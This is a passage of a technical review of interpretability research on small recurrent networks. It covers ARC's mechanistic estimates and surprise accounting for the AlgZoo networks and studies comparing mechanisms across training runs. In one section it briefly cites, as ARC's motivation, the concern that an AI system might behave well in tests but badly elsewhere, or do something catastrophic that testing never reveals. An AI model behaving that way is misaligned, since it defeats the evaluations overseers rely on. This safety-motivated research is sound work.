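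The usual alternative is random sampling: running the network on random sequences and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error after k sequences is p(1−p)/k. For the 432-parameter network, this gives a typical error of 2.1 percentage points with 100 sequences and 0.21 with 10,000.

A mechanistic estimate can also involve running the network on some inputs, but it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a network that takes strings of bits. Suppose the strings have 20 bits and an analysis of the weights predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested strings. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 strings to the other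 million.

ARC judges a mechanistic estimate by comparing its squared error with that of sampling using the same amount of compute. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable description of the network's structure, some mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling for any amount of compute. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, and the description could simply contain the answer, ARC averages the error for the networks in AlgZoo over many versions of a network, made by adding noise to the weights or by training from different random seeds.

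ARC accepts a mechanistic estimate in place of a proof. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts, so in a large network it either guarantees little or becomes unmanageably long. A mechanistic estimate can assume that two parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection, much as one would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. The estimate can therefore be wrong, and new information about the structure can change it.

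### Counting surprise

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, expresses in bits how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation assumes without explaining. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour is given those facts. An outcome with probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits.

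ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Its two halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
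| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final row shows that one half computes the exact opposite of the other. "X or not X" is always true, so nothing remains to explain. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other, so it did not expect a better explanation.

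ARC claims full understanding of a trained network if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. This number is at most the number of bits needed to write down the weights. It also depends on prior expectations. Counting one bit for the OR gate, for example, assumes that AND and OR were equally likely.

### Ten parameters

The hand-built version of the smallest network has two units, a and b:

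a(t+1) = ReLU(−a(t) + b(t) + x(t))

b(t+1) = ReLU(a(t) − b(t) − x(t))

The score for the first position is a − b, and the score for the second is b − a. With the inputs 3 and then 1, the state goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly outputs the second position.

It does so for every pair of unequal numbers. After the first input x₀, unit a holds its positive part and unit b its negative part, so a − b = x₀. At the second input x₁, unit a therefore receives x₁ − x₀ and unit b receives x₀ − x₁. The final scores are also x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number gets the higher score.

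Training produced less tidy weights. In a ReLU network, one can double a unit's value and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. ARC uses this freedom to set the input weights to exactly +1 and −1, which leaves

a(t+1) = ReLU(−p a(t) + q b(t) + x(t))

b(t+1) = ReLU(r a(t) − s b(t) − x(t))

Here p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. If x₀ is positive, the state after the first step is (x₀, 0). At the second step, unit a is active if x₁ is above p x₀, and unit b is active if x₁ is below r x₀. This divides the positive values of x₀ into three regions: one where only a is active, one where only b is, and one where both are. Negative values of x₀ give three more. In each region, the second score minus the first is

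A x₀ − B x₁

with positive numbers A and B that depend on the region. In the four regions with a single active unit, this difference always has the correct sign. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the two numbers are hardest to tell apart. There the network is always right only if A equals B.

A and B can be equal even when the individual weights differ from the hand-built ones. For example, if both units affect the scores equally, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2 also make A and B equal for positive x₀, because the two deviations cancel. In the trained network, A and B agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

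The remaining mismatch slightly tilts the line along which the network switches its answer. Between this line and x₀ = x₁ are two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin, in which the network is wrong. Each has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. A pair of standard normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle:

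(1/2,048)/(2π) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would yield only about one error per 13,000 pairs. The analysis also identifies which inputs the network gets wrong.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
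| whether A or B is larger in each region with one active unit | 4 |
| A and B agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the two other regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third check appears to be redundant. For example, where only a is active and x₀ is positive, A/B equals p, so the second check has already shown that A is smaller. The same holds in the other three regions, so dropping the third check would reduce the total to 36 bits. ARC finds it plausible that training involved 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make A and B nearly equal. ARC therefore claims to understand this network fully, though it estimated the amount of optimisation by judgement and did not measure it.

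### Thirty-two parameters

The analysis of the smallest network checked every linear region, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with sequence length. If an explanation had to check each region separately, its surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for the network with four units and three inputs. In the hand-built two-unit network, for example, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of a and b and reverses the signs of both scores, so an analysis of positive x₀ also covers negative x₀. In a trained network such a symmetry holds only roughly, so treating it as exact introduces some error.

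ARC produced two estimates of this network's accuracy, which assumed different symmetries and required different amounts of computation. They were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less certain of that than it is for the smallest one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is wrong about once in 10,000 sequences, compared with about once in 67 for the trained network.

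### A running maximum in two units

For the 432-parameter network, ARC instead looked for units with a recognisable function. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the other 14. Their weights are close to whole numbers, and rounding them gives

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t))

h₄(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − h₂(t) − h₄(t))

Let m be the sum h₂ + h₄. Neither unit can be negative, so the first ReLU has no effect and unit 2 takes the value m. Unit 4 takes the value ReLU(x − m), which is the amount by which the new input exceeds m. Their new sum is

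m + ReLU(x − m) = max(m, x)

Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds any increase due to the latest input. Together they store the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

### Leaving one number out

Units 6, 7 and 1 use this running maximum. With rounded weights, their equations are

h₇(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t) − x(t))

h₆(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) − x(t))

h₁(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t) + h₆(t) − h₇(t) − x(t))

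Since ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, each of these units holds the maximum of some set of inputs, minus the latest input. For unit 7, that set is every input so far. Unit 6 reads only the older maximum in unit 2, so its set leaves out the input just before the latest one. In the equation for unit 1, subtracting h₇ and adding h₆ replaces the full maximum with the incomplete one. Unit 1 uses these values one step later, when the missing input is two steps before the latest.

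For the sequence 1, 4, 2, 3, the units take these values:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Running maximum | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the last input, unit 7 holds 4 − 3 = 1. Unit 6 leaves out the 2, which does not change the maximum, so it also holds 1. Unit 1 leaves out the 4. The largest remaining number is 3, so unit 1 holds 0.

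ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. Leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest number. A full set would therefore give the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but not always the position of the second-largest, which the task requires. The sequences 5, 4, 1, 2 and 5, 1, 4, 2 have the same leave-one-out maxima but different answers, so the network must also store other information.

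ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. Some of its errors may occur because the maxima it computes cannot fall below zero, while the second-largest of ten standard normal numbers is negative about 1.1% of the time.

### Where the account stops

The five units have only a few strong connections, so their functions could be read from the weights. Most of the other 11 have many more. The hand-built network does not help much with these units, because most units of the trained network have no known counterpart in it. The hand-built network performs the task well, but it uses 22 units, and the trained network has too few to work the same way.

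Rounding the weights also introduces errors that ARC has not accounted for. If unit 2 kept its value with a weight of 1.02 instead of 1, a maximum of 2 would grow to about 2.3 over eight steps, and the network could miss a new maximum of 2.2. Units that depend on several others are affected by the errors in all of them. An explanation that ignores these errors cannot predict how often the network will fail.

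ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine features like the running maximum with the symmetry-based analysis of the smaller networks, and that most of this would have to be automated. It has posed an open challenge to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does.

### What readers found

Readers soon posted partial analyses in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One of them studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their recurrent input was approximately

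a(δ) M + b(δ) max(S, 0)

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the time since the largest arrived. The coefficients a and b differ between units. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the recurrent input, and about 95% for some subsets of the data.

ARC's circuit implies this formula for three of the four units. For example, the recurrent input to unit 6 is the maximum of the numbers excluding the latest one. This equals S if the latest number was the largest and M otherwise, so a and b switch between 0 and 1 depending on δ. The fit supports ARC's interpretation of those three units and extends it to unit 8. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the coefficients and did not yet know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

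Another reader proposed that the hidden state follows a spiral after an important number arrives, and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. If the state turned 36 degrees per step, for example, it would turn 108 degrees after a number that arrived three steps before the end, and the output weights for that position could point in the same direction. A smaller displacement, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

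Someone asked in reply whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in the activity. The reader then recorded which units were active at each step. Once the active units are known, each step is linear, so one can multiply the matrices for the remaining steps into a single matrix. The largest eigenvalues of these products had magnitudes between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it came second.

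However, this calculation covers only sequences in which every number except the largest two is zero, and the reader had found that the network is always right on those. On ordinary sequences, 4.7% of its answers are wrong, and these errors must therefore depend on the eight smaller numbers that the calculation leaves out. The reader also found that disabling almost any unit severely reduced accuracy, so an explanation of a few units cannot account for the network's performance.

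### Does understanding require an estimate?

By ARC's standard, nobody has explained the 432-parameter network, even though the running maximum is a clear and useful description of two of its units. Most explanations other researchers have given for recurrent networks would also fail this standard. For example, Michaud and colleagues extracted a readable program for binary addition but did not use it to estimate how often the original network makes mistakes. They arguably understood the network's method anyway. Sampling already measures accuracy with little computation, so a researcher who wants to know how a network works may not need another way to measure accuracy.

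ARC uses its standard mainly because sampling fails when the event of interest is very rare. ARC wants to estimate the probability that an AI system will do something catastrophic, which might never happen in any feasible number of tests. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it, while someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about three million runs in total.

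A related reason is that a system might behave well in tests but badly elsewhere, so ARC wants estimates that never extrapolate from observed behaviour, whether of the whole network or its parts. ARC also argues that large language models can easily perform the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand these networks.

These are good reasons to want mechanistic estimates, but they do not show that every explanation must provide one. The 432-parameter challenge is also a hard test of ARC's own aim, because the network is wrong on about one in 21 sequences, and sampling is good at measuring an error rate that high. An analysis could do worse than sampling here and still be useful for predicting rare errors, as analysis was for the ten-parameter network.

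Conversely, a method could meet the standard without giving anyone insight. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network might be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read. An algorithm would use the explanation to compute the estimate. ARC therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

ARC's progress since then has mainly been on networks with random weights and no recurrent connections, for which it has estimation methods that outperform sampling. It expects random RNNs to be much harder because they use the same weights at every step, which allows more complicated structure to arise by chance. For trained networks, ARC must also find the structure that training has created and use it to improve the estimate. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC says that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of this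 problem, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

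## Whether networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism (2019 to 2026)

A complete explanation of ARC's 432-parameter network would cover only one set of weights, and another training run on the same task might produce a different mechanism. Researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of networks on the same task and compared them to find out how often this happens. The answer depends on the task, on what they compare and on whether they test the networks outside the training conditions.

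### Similar fixed points, different geometry

The main evidence for a common mechanism comes from *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, generating sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy inputs depending on the context. The networks covered four architectures (the simple RNN, update gate RNN, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes from 64 to 256 units, and four strengths of penalty on large weights. The researchers trained each of these 96 combinations from 30 random seeds.

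They first compared the geometry of the hidden states, meaning how the states for different inputs lie relative to one another. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y contain two networks' activities, with one row for each moment of the same trials and one column for each unit, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

CKA = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

where |M| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 1 if rotating one network's states and rescaling them all equally gives the other network's states. It is 0 if the two sets of activities are uncorrelated. Suppose both networks store the same two uncorrelated signals with equal variance, and the second network then triples the amplitude of one. CKA falls to 0.78, although both networks still store the same information.

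CKA and the researchers' main measure, which is based on correlations between the networks' principal components, gave similar results. Networks with the same architecture or activation function tended to have similar geometry. But the measures were poor indicators of function. On the context-dependent task, trained and untrained ReLU networks resembled each other more than they resembled tanh networks, even though the untrained ones could not do the task.

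The fixed points varied much less. For the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the trajectories they had started near each fixed point to draw a graph of how the points connect, regardless of their positions in state space. These graphs, which describe the fixed points' topology, were very similar across architectures and activation functions. The sine-wave networks also shared a topology, with one fixed point for each frequency.

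The graph comparison worked only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded any network that didn't have the most common number. This removed less than 10% of the networks, but these were the ones most likely to have a different mechanism. The evidence for a shared mechanism was also weaker in the context-dependent task. All the architectures had approximate line attractors, but the topology differed between tanh and ReLU networks. Simple RNNs stored the sum along one direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks spread it over many such directions.

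### Different behaviour outside the training range

Two units are enough to allow several solutions to an easy task. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained two-unit tanh networks to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in ten time units. They started from 10,000 random sets of weights and found networks that settled near the target, networks that followed a limit cycle near it, and networks that passed through it before decaying to zero. Linear equations can illustrate all three:

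| What the state does | Equations | State at time 10 | State at time 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| settles at the target | dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = x₁ | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| circles through the target | dx₁/dt = −0.157x₂, dx₂/dt = 0.157x₁ | (0.00, 1.00) | (−1.00, 0.00) |
| passes the target, then decays | dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁, dx₂/dt = 14.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ | (0.01, 1.00) | (0.00, 0.01) |

The training error depends only on the state at time 10, so it is the same for all these solutions. Some of the trained solutions formed a continuous family, and others were isolated in weight space. Isolated solutions can arise in the circling system because its state must complete either a quarter turn or one and a quarter turns by time 10, and no speed in between works.

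Turner and colleagues then trained 400 simple RNNs, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three harder tasks. In one, the network received a "Ready" pulse, then a "Set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and had to wait for the same interval again before responding. Some networks timed the two intervals in separate regions of state space, while others used the same path for both. If such a path takes 60 steps and the Set pulse arrives after 40, the pulse has to move the state back from 20 steps before the end of the path to 40 steps before it.

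The networks behaved differently when the intervals were longer. A network that timed both intervals along one path could reach the end of the path before the Set pulse arrived, and so respond too early. One network with separate regions had a limit cycle, and its activity kept circling until the Set pulse arrived. In a task that required remembering the size of a pulse, some networks used slow points and others used limit cycles. One of the limit-cycle networks gave oscillating answers when the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training.

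Turner and colleagues counted the kinds of solution by running each network for a long time with different inputs, then merging states that had the same output and the same input-dependent past and future. This produced a graph for each network, and four graphs accounted for most of the 400 interval-timing networks. A classifier could partly predict a network's graph from its activity during ordinary trials, without unusual inputs.

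Turner and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2019 study to the choice of tasks and the unfamiliar inputs. The tasks may matter more. A flip-flop network must hold each bit for an unpredictable time, which favours stable states. A timing network can finish its trial while its state is still moving, and the training error does not depend on where the state goes afterwards.

### What makes networks more alike

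In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) investigated what determines how much networks trained on the same task vary. Solution degeneracy means that many internally different networks can perform the same task equally well. They trained 3,400 networks across four tasks: flip-flop memory, sine-wave generation, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random initial weights and stopped when the training error reached a fixed threshold for the task.

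They measured variation at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or delay and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' recurrent matrices after renumbering the units so that the matrices matched as closely as possible.

For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares how the hidden states change over time. CKA treats the moments of a trial as separate samples, so it would give the same result if someone shuffled their order in both networks. DSA instead combines each state with several earlier ones and fits a matrix A that predicts the next combined state. The distance between two networks is

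d = min |A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹|

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. If one network has a single variable that keeps 90% of its value at each step and another has one that keeps 60%, the distance is 0.3. In the CKA example, tripling a signal's amplitude does not change how quickly it fades, so the DSA distance can be zero even though CKA is 0.78. Huang and colleagues also compared separate sets of trajectories from the same network. These distances were on average about a tenth of those between different networks, so measurement noise does not explain the differences.

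| What increases | Variation in behaviour | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | falls | falls | rises |
| Strength of feature learning | rises | falls | rises |
| Network size | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | falls | falls | falls |

Tasks were more complex when networks had to handle more inputs and outputs at once, such as more bits in the flip-flop task. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins predicted that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. The results support this for dynamics and behaviour but not for weights, which differed more between networks trained on harder tasks. Harder tasks also caused more feature learning, which is the extent to which training changes a network's internal responses instead of using those its random starting weights already provide. This moved the weights further from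 where they began, which may be why they ended further apart.

Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike under training conditions, but made their behaviour more varied on trials longer than those used in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks overfitted the training conditions. To test the effect of size, the researchers scaled the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning constant, because widening a network normally weakens feature learning, which can make its dynamics more varied.

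The weight distance probably overstates the differences between mechanisms. In a tanh network, reversing the sign of a unit's activity and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Renumbering the units does not undo this, so two networks with the same mechanism can appear far apart. The behavioural measure can understate differences, because two networks can have equal errors but fail on different inputs. The table gives only the direction of each effect, and lower average variation does not mean that all the networks have converged on one mechanism.

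### The activation function changes the circuit

Two networks can have similar fixed points but reach them through different circuits. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (Tolmachev and Engel, 2025) trained ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks of 100 units on three tasks. For each activation function, 100 networks had unrestricted weights and another 100 had only units that were either excitatory or inhibitory. The activation function affected the networks' activity and fixed points much more than this restriction did.

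On the context-dependent choice task, they fitted small circuits to the activity of ten networks of each type, using Langdon and Engel's method. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context inhibited the units for the irrelevant input. In tanh networks, the context pushed those units so close to their maximum value that further input had almost no effect. These mechanisms predict different responses to an irrelevant input s that is stronger than any in training. For example, suppose the context contributes −2 to a ReLU unit and +2 to a tanh unit:

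| Irrelevant input s | ReLU unit, max(0, s − 2) | Tanh unit, tanh(s + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 |

A weak input changes neither unit much. A strong input overcomes the ReLU unit's inhibition but still hardly affects the tanh unit. As predicted, strong irrelevant inputs biased the choices of the full ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the full tanh networks.

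This test matters because it used choices made by the original networks. The small circuits had the same activation function as the networks they described, which could have created an artificial difference between the circuits. The activation function does not strictly determine the circuit, since sigmoid units also saturate but the sigmoid networks relied on inhibition. Tolmachev and Engel conclude that a shared fixed-point topology is not enough to show that two networks solve a task the same way. They add that people are also susceptible to strong irrelevant stimuli, so tanh networks may be a poor model of this kind of choice.

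### Penalising the usual solution

Random seeds sample only the solutions that training tends to reach. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for others by penalising similarity to a network they had already trained. The new network minimises

L + λ S

where L is the task error, λ is the strength of the penalty, and S is the fraction of the first network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the new network's activity. Before calculating S, they remove the activity that affects the output, because any two networks with the same output must be similar in that respect. They can then train a third network with penalties for similarity to both of the first two.

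The direction of prediction matters because a new network could copy the first network's mechanism and add a large amount of irrelevant activity. If the copied part made up 1% of the new network's variance, the first network might predict only that 1%, and the two would look very different. But the new network would still predict the first network's activity perfectly, so penalising prediction in this second direction prevents such a copy from passing as a different mechanism.

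Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary tanh networks on context-dependent integration, with ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 formed the standard line attractors. The penalised networks instead used oscillations, and the shape of a trajectory showed which context was active. These networks had unstable fixed points but did not seem to use them directly to store the sum. On the flip-flop task, penalised networks also stored bits without fixed-point attractors. Qian and Pehlevan report that penalised networks sometimes performed better than ordinary ones in difficult or unfamiliar conditions, so their solutions were not simply damaged versions of the usual one.

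### Changing the mechanism while keeping the output

Penalised training does not reveal whether the alternatives are close to the usual solution in weight space. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start from a trained network and change its weights gradually while preserving its outputs. Their method, published in September 2026, works as follows:

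1. Measure how far the outputs have moved from those of the original network on a fixed set of inputs. If θ stands for all the weights, the measure is L(θ) = ½ × the average of |f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)|², which is zero at the original weights θ₀.
2. Find the directions in which the weights can move with little effect on L. For a small change δ from the original weights, L is approximately ½ δᵀHδ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The eigenvectors of H with eigenvalues close to zero are the flat directions.
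3. Take a small step in a random combination of flat directions.
4. Reduce L with a few steps of gradient descent, because the approximation in step 2 is not exact.
5. If L is still above a set limit, reject the move and try a smaller one. Recompute the flat directions after a rejection and at regular intervals, since they change as the weights move.

A model with two weights and the output w₁w₂x illustrates the process. Both weights start at 1, and the only test input is x = 1. The flat direction is (1, −1), since raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount almost preserves their product. A step to (1.1, 0.9) gives a product of 0.99. Gradient descent then moves the weights to about (1.1045, 0.9054), which brings the product back to 1. The new flat direction is perpendicular to (0.9054, 1.1045), so the next step goes in a slightly different direction. By repeating these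 steps, the program can follow the curve w₁w₂ = 1 far from where it started.

To steer the process, researchers can replace the random step with the gradient of a chosen quantity, such as the CKA or DSA distance from the original network. The program multiplies the gradient's component along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is now the eigenvalue and μ is a threshold. If μ is 0.001, the gradient keeps 99% of its component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.00001, but only 0.1% along one with eigenvalue 1.

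Huang and colleagues applied this to five flip-flop networks, each with 64 tanh units and 4,611 parameters. In their main comparison, all the altered networks had an accuracy above 0.999. With random steps, eight separate regions replaced the eight stable fixed points. Within each region, the state kept drifting, but almost entirely in directions that do not affect the readout, so the output stayed constant.

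The altered network has the same eight memories, and a finite-state machine extracted from it would probably be the same as before, but a description in terms of fixed points would be wrong. Measured by CKA and DSA, the altered network is about as far from the original as ordinary networks trained from different seeds are from each other. A small CKA or DSA distance is therefore weak evidence that two networks have the same kind of attractor.

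Steering produced much larger distances with smaller changes to the weights, but some of the resulting networks were fragile. The one steered by CKA recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its hidden state, and the one steered by DSA lost its memory during long delays. These two networks match the original only in conditions close to training, so they are worse solutions if the task includes resisting disturbances or remembering for longer.

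The outcome was different in a recurrent network trained to find the source of an odour, where the same method found a strategy that followed the edge of the plume instead of heading straight into it. The altered network performed better than the original when the odour was sparse or the wind changed direction.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method preserves outputs only approximately and on a limited set of inputs. It also searches near the starting network, so it can miss distant solutions. The flip-flop results still show that very different mechanisms can lie close to the usual one, where ordinary training did not reach.

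### Efficient memories and robust ones

An October 2026 paper gives one reason why training might prefer persistent states. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analyse a linear network that receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ:

dx/dt = −x + W x + b u

y = c · x

The output is free at all other times. Among the networks that solve this task, they look for the one that minimises

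total squared activity + λ (|W|² + |b|²)

Here λ sets the penalty on large weights relative to the penalty on activity, and c has length 1. When the penalty on weights is relatively very large, the best W has rank one and stores the number in a single direction, along which activity hardly decays. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small starting weights also leads to a rank-one solution of this kind. The line attractors and slow points in trained networks may therefore partly reflect the tendency of training to favor small weights.

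When low activity matters more than small weights, a long chain is better. The pulse starts small and grows as it passes from one direction of activity to the next, reaching the readout at the right time. For a delay of 10 and a pulse of size 1, the total squared activity is at least 27 with a single decaying direction. A chain of 100 units can reduce it to about 0.3, but needs much larger weights.

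The chain also amplifies random disturbances early in the delay along with the stored number, and the networks with the lowest activity were the most sensitive to noise. Favouring small weights, low activity or robustness therefore leads to different parts of the solution space. Qian and Pehlevan report similar results for nonlinear networks.

In the networks with low activity, the directions in which activity varied most were not the ones in which a small change most affected the output. Principal component analysis works well on many ordinary trained networks, but it might therefore mislead researchers studying a brain that evolved to save energy.

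### Conclusions from a single network

The evidence on both sides is compatible if many solutions exist and ordinary training strongly favours some of them. The strength of this bias depends on the task. All 40 of Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks formed line attractors, whereas Turner and colleagues found several kinds of solution by changing only the random seed.

Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that larger networks varied less between training runs. In image classifiers, the 2026 study found that larger networks have a greater share of flat directions, which are ways to change the weights without changing the outputs. As networks grow, training may therefore reach a narrower set of solutions even though more are possible. Nobody has yet measured both effects in the same recurrent networks.

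None of this undermines an explanation of one network if interventions have confirmed it, but the explanation may not apply to other networks. Finding eight fixed points in a three-bit flip-flop network does not show that the task requires them. Finding them in thousands of similar networks would not show this either, because those networks share a training method. A single network that stores three bits without fixed points is enough to disprove the requirement.

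The weaker claim that training usually produces fixed points is easier to test but still requires many networks. If 30 independent runs all produce the same mechanism, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of runs under those settings would produce a different one. After a single run, that upper limit is 95%. Changing the activation function requires a new set of runs, as the tanh and ReLU networks show.

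Comparisons with brains need more caution, because a brain may use a solution that training does not favour, as the rival accounts of context-dependent choice showed. To support one mechanism over the alternatives, a researcher would have to build networks that solve the task in other ways and find an experiment in which the networks' predictions differ, such as one with a longer delay or a stronger distracting input.
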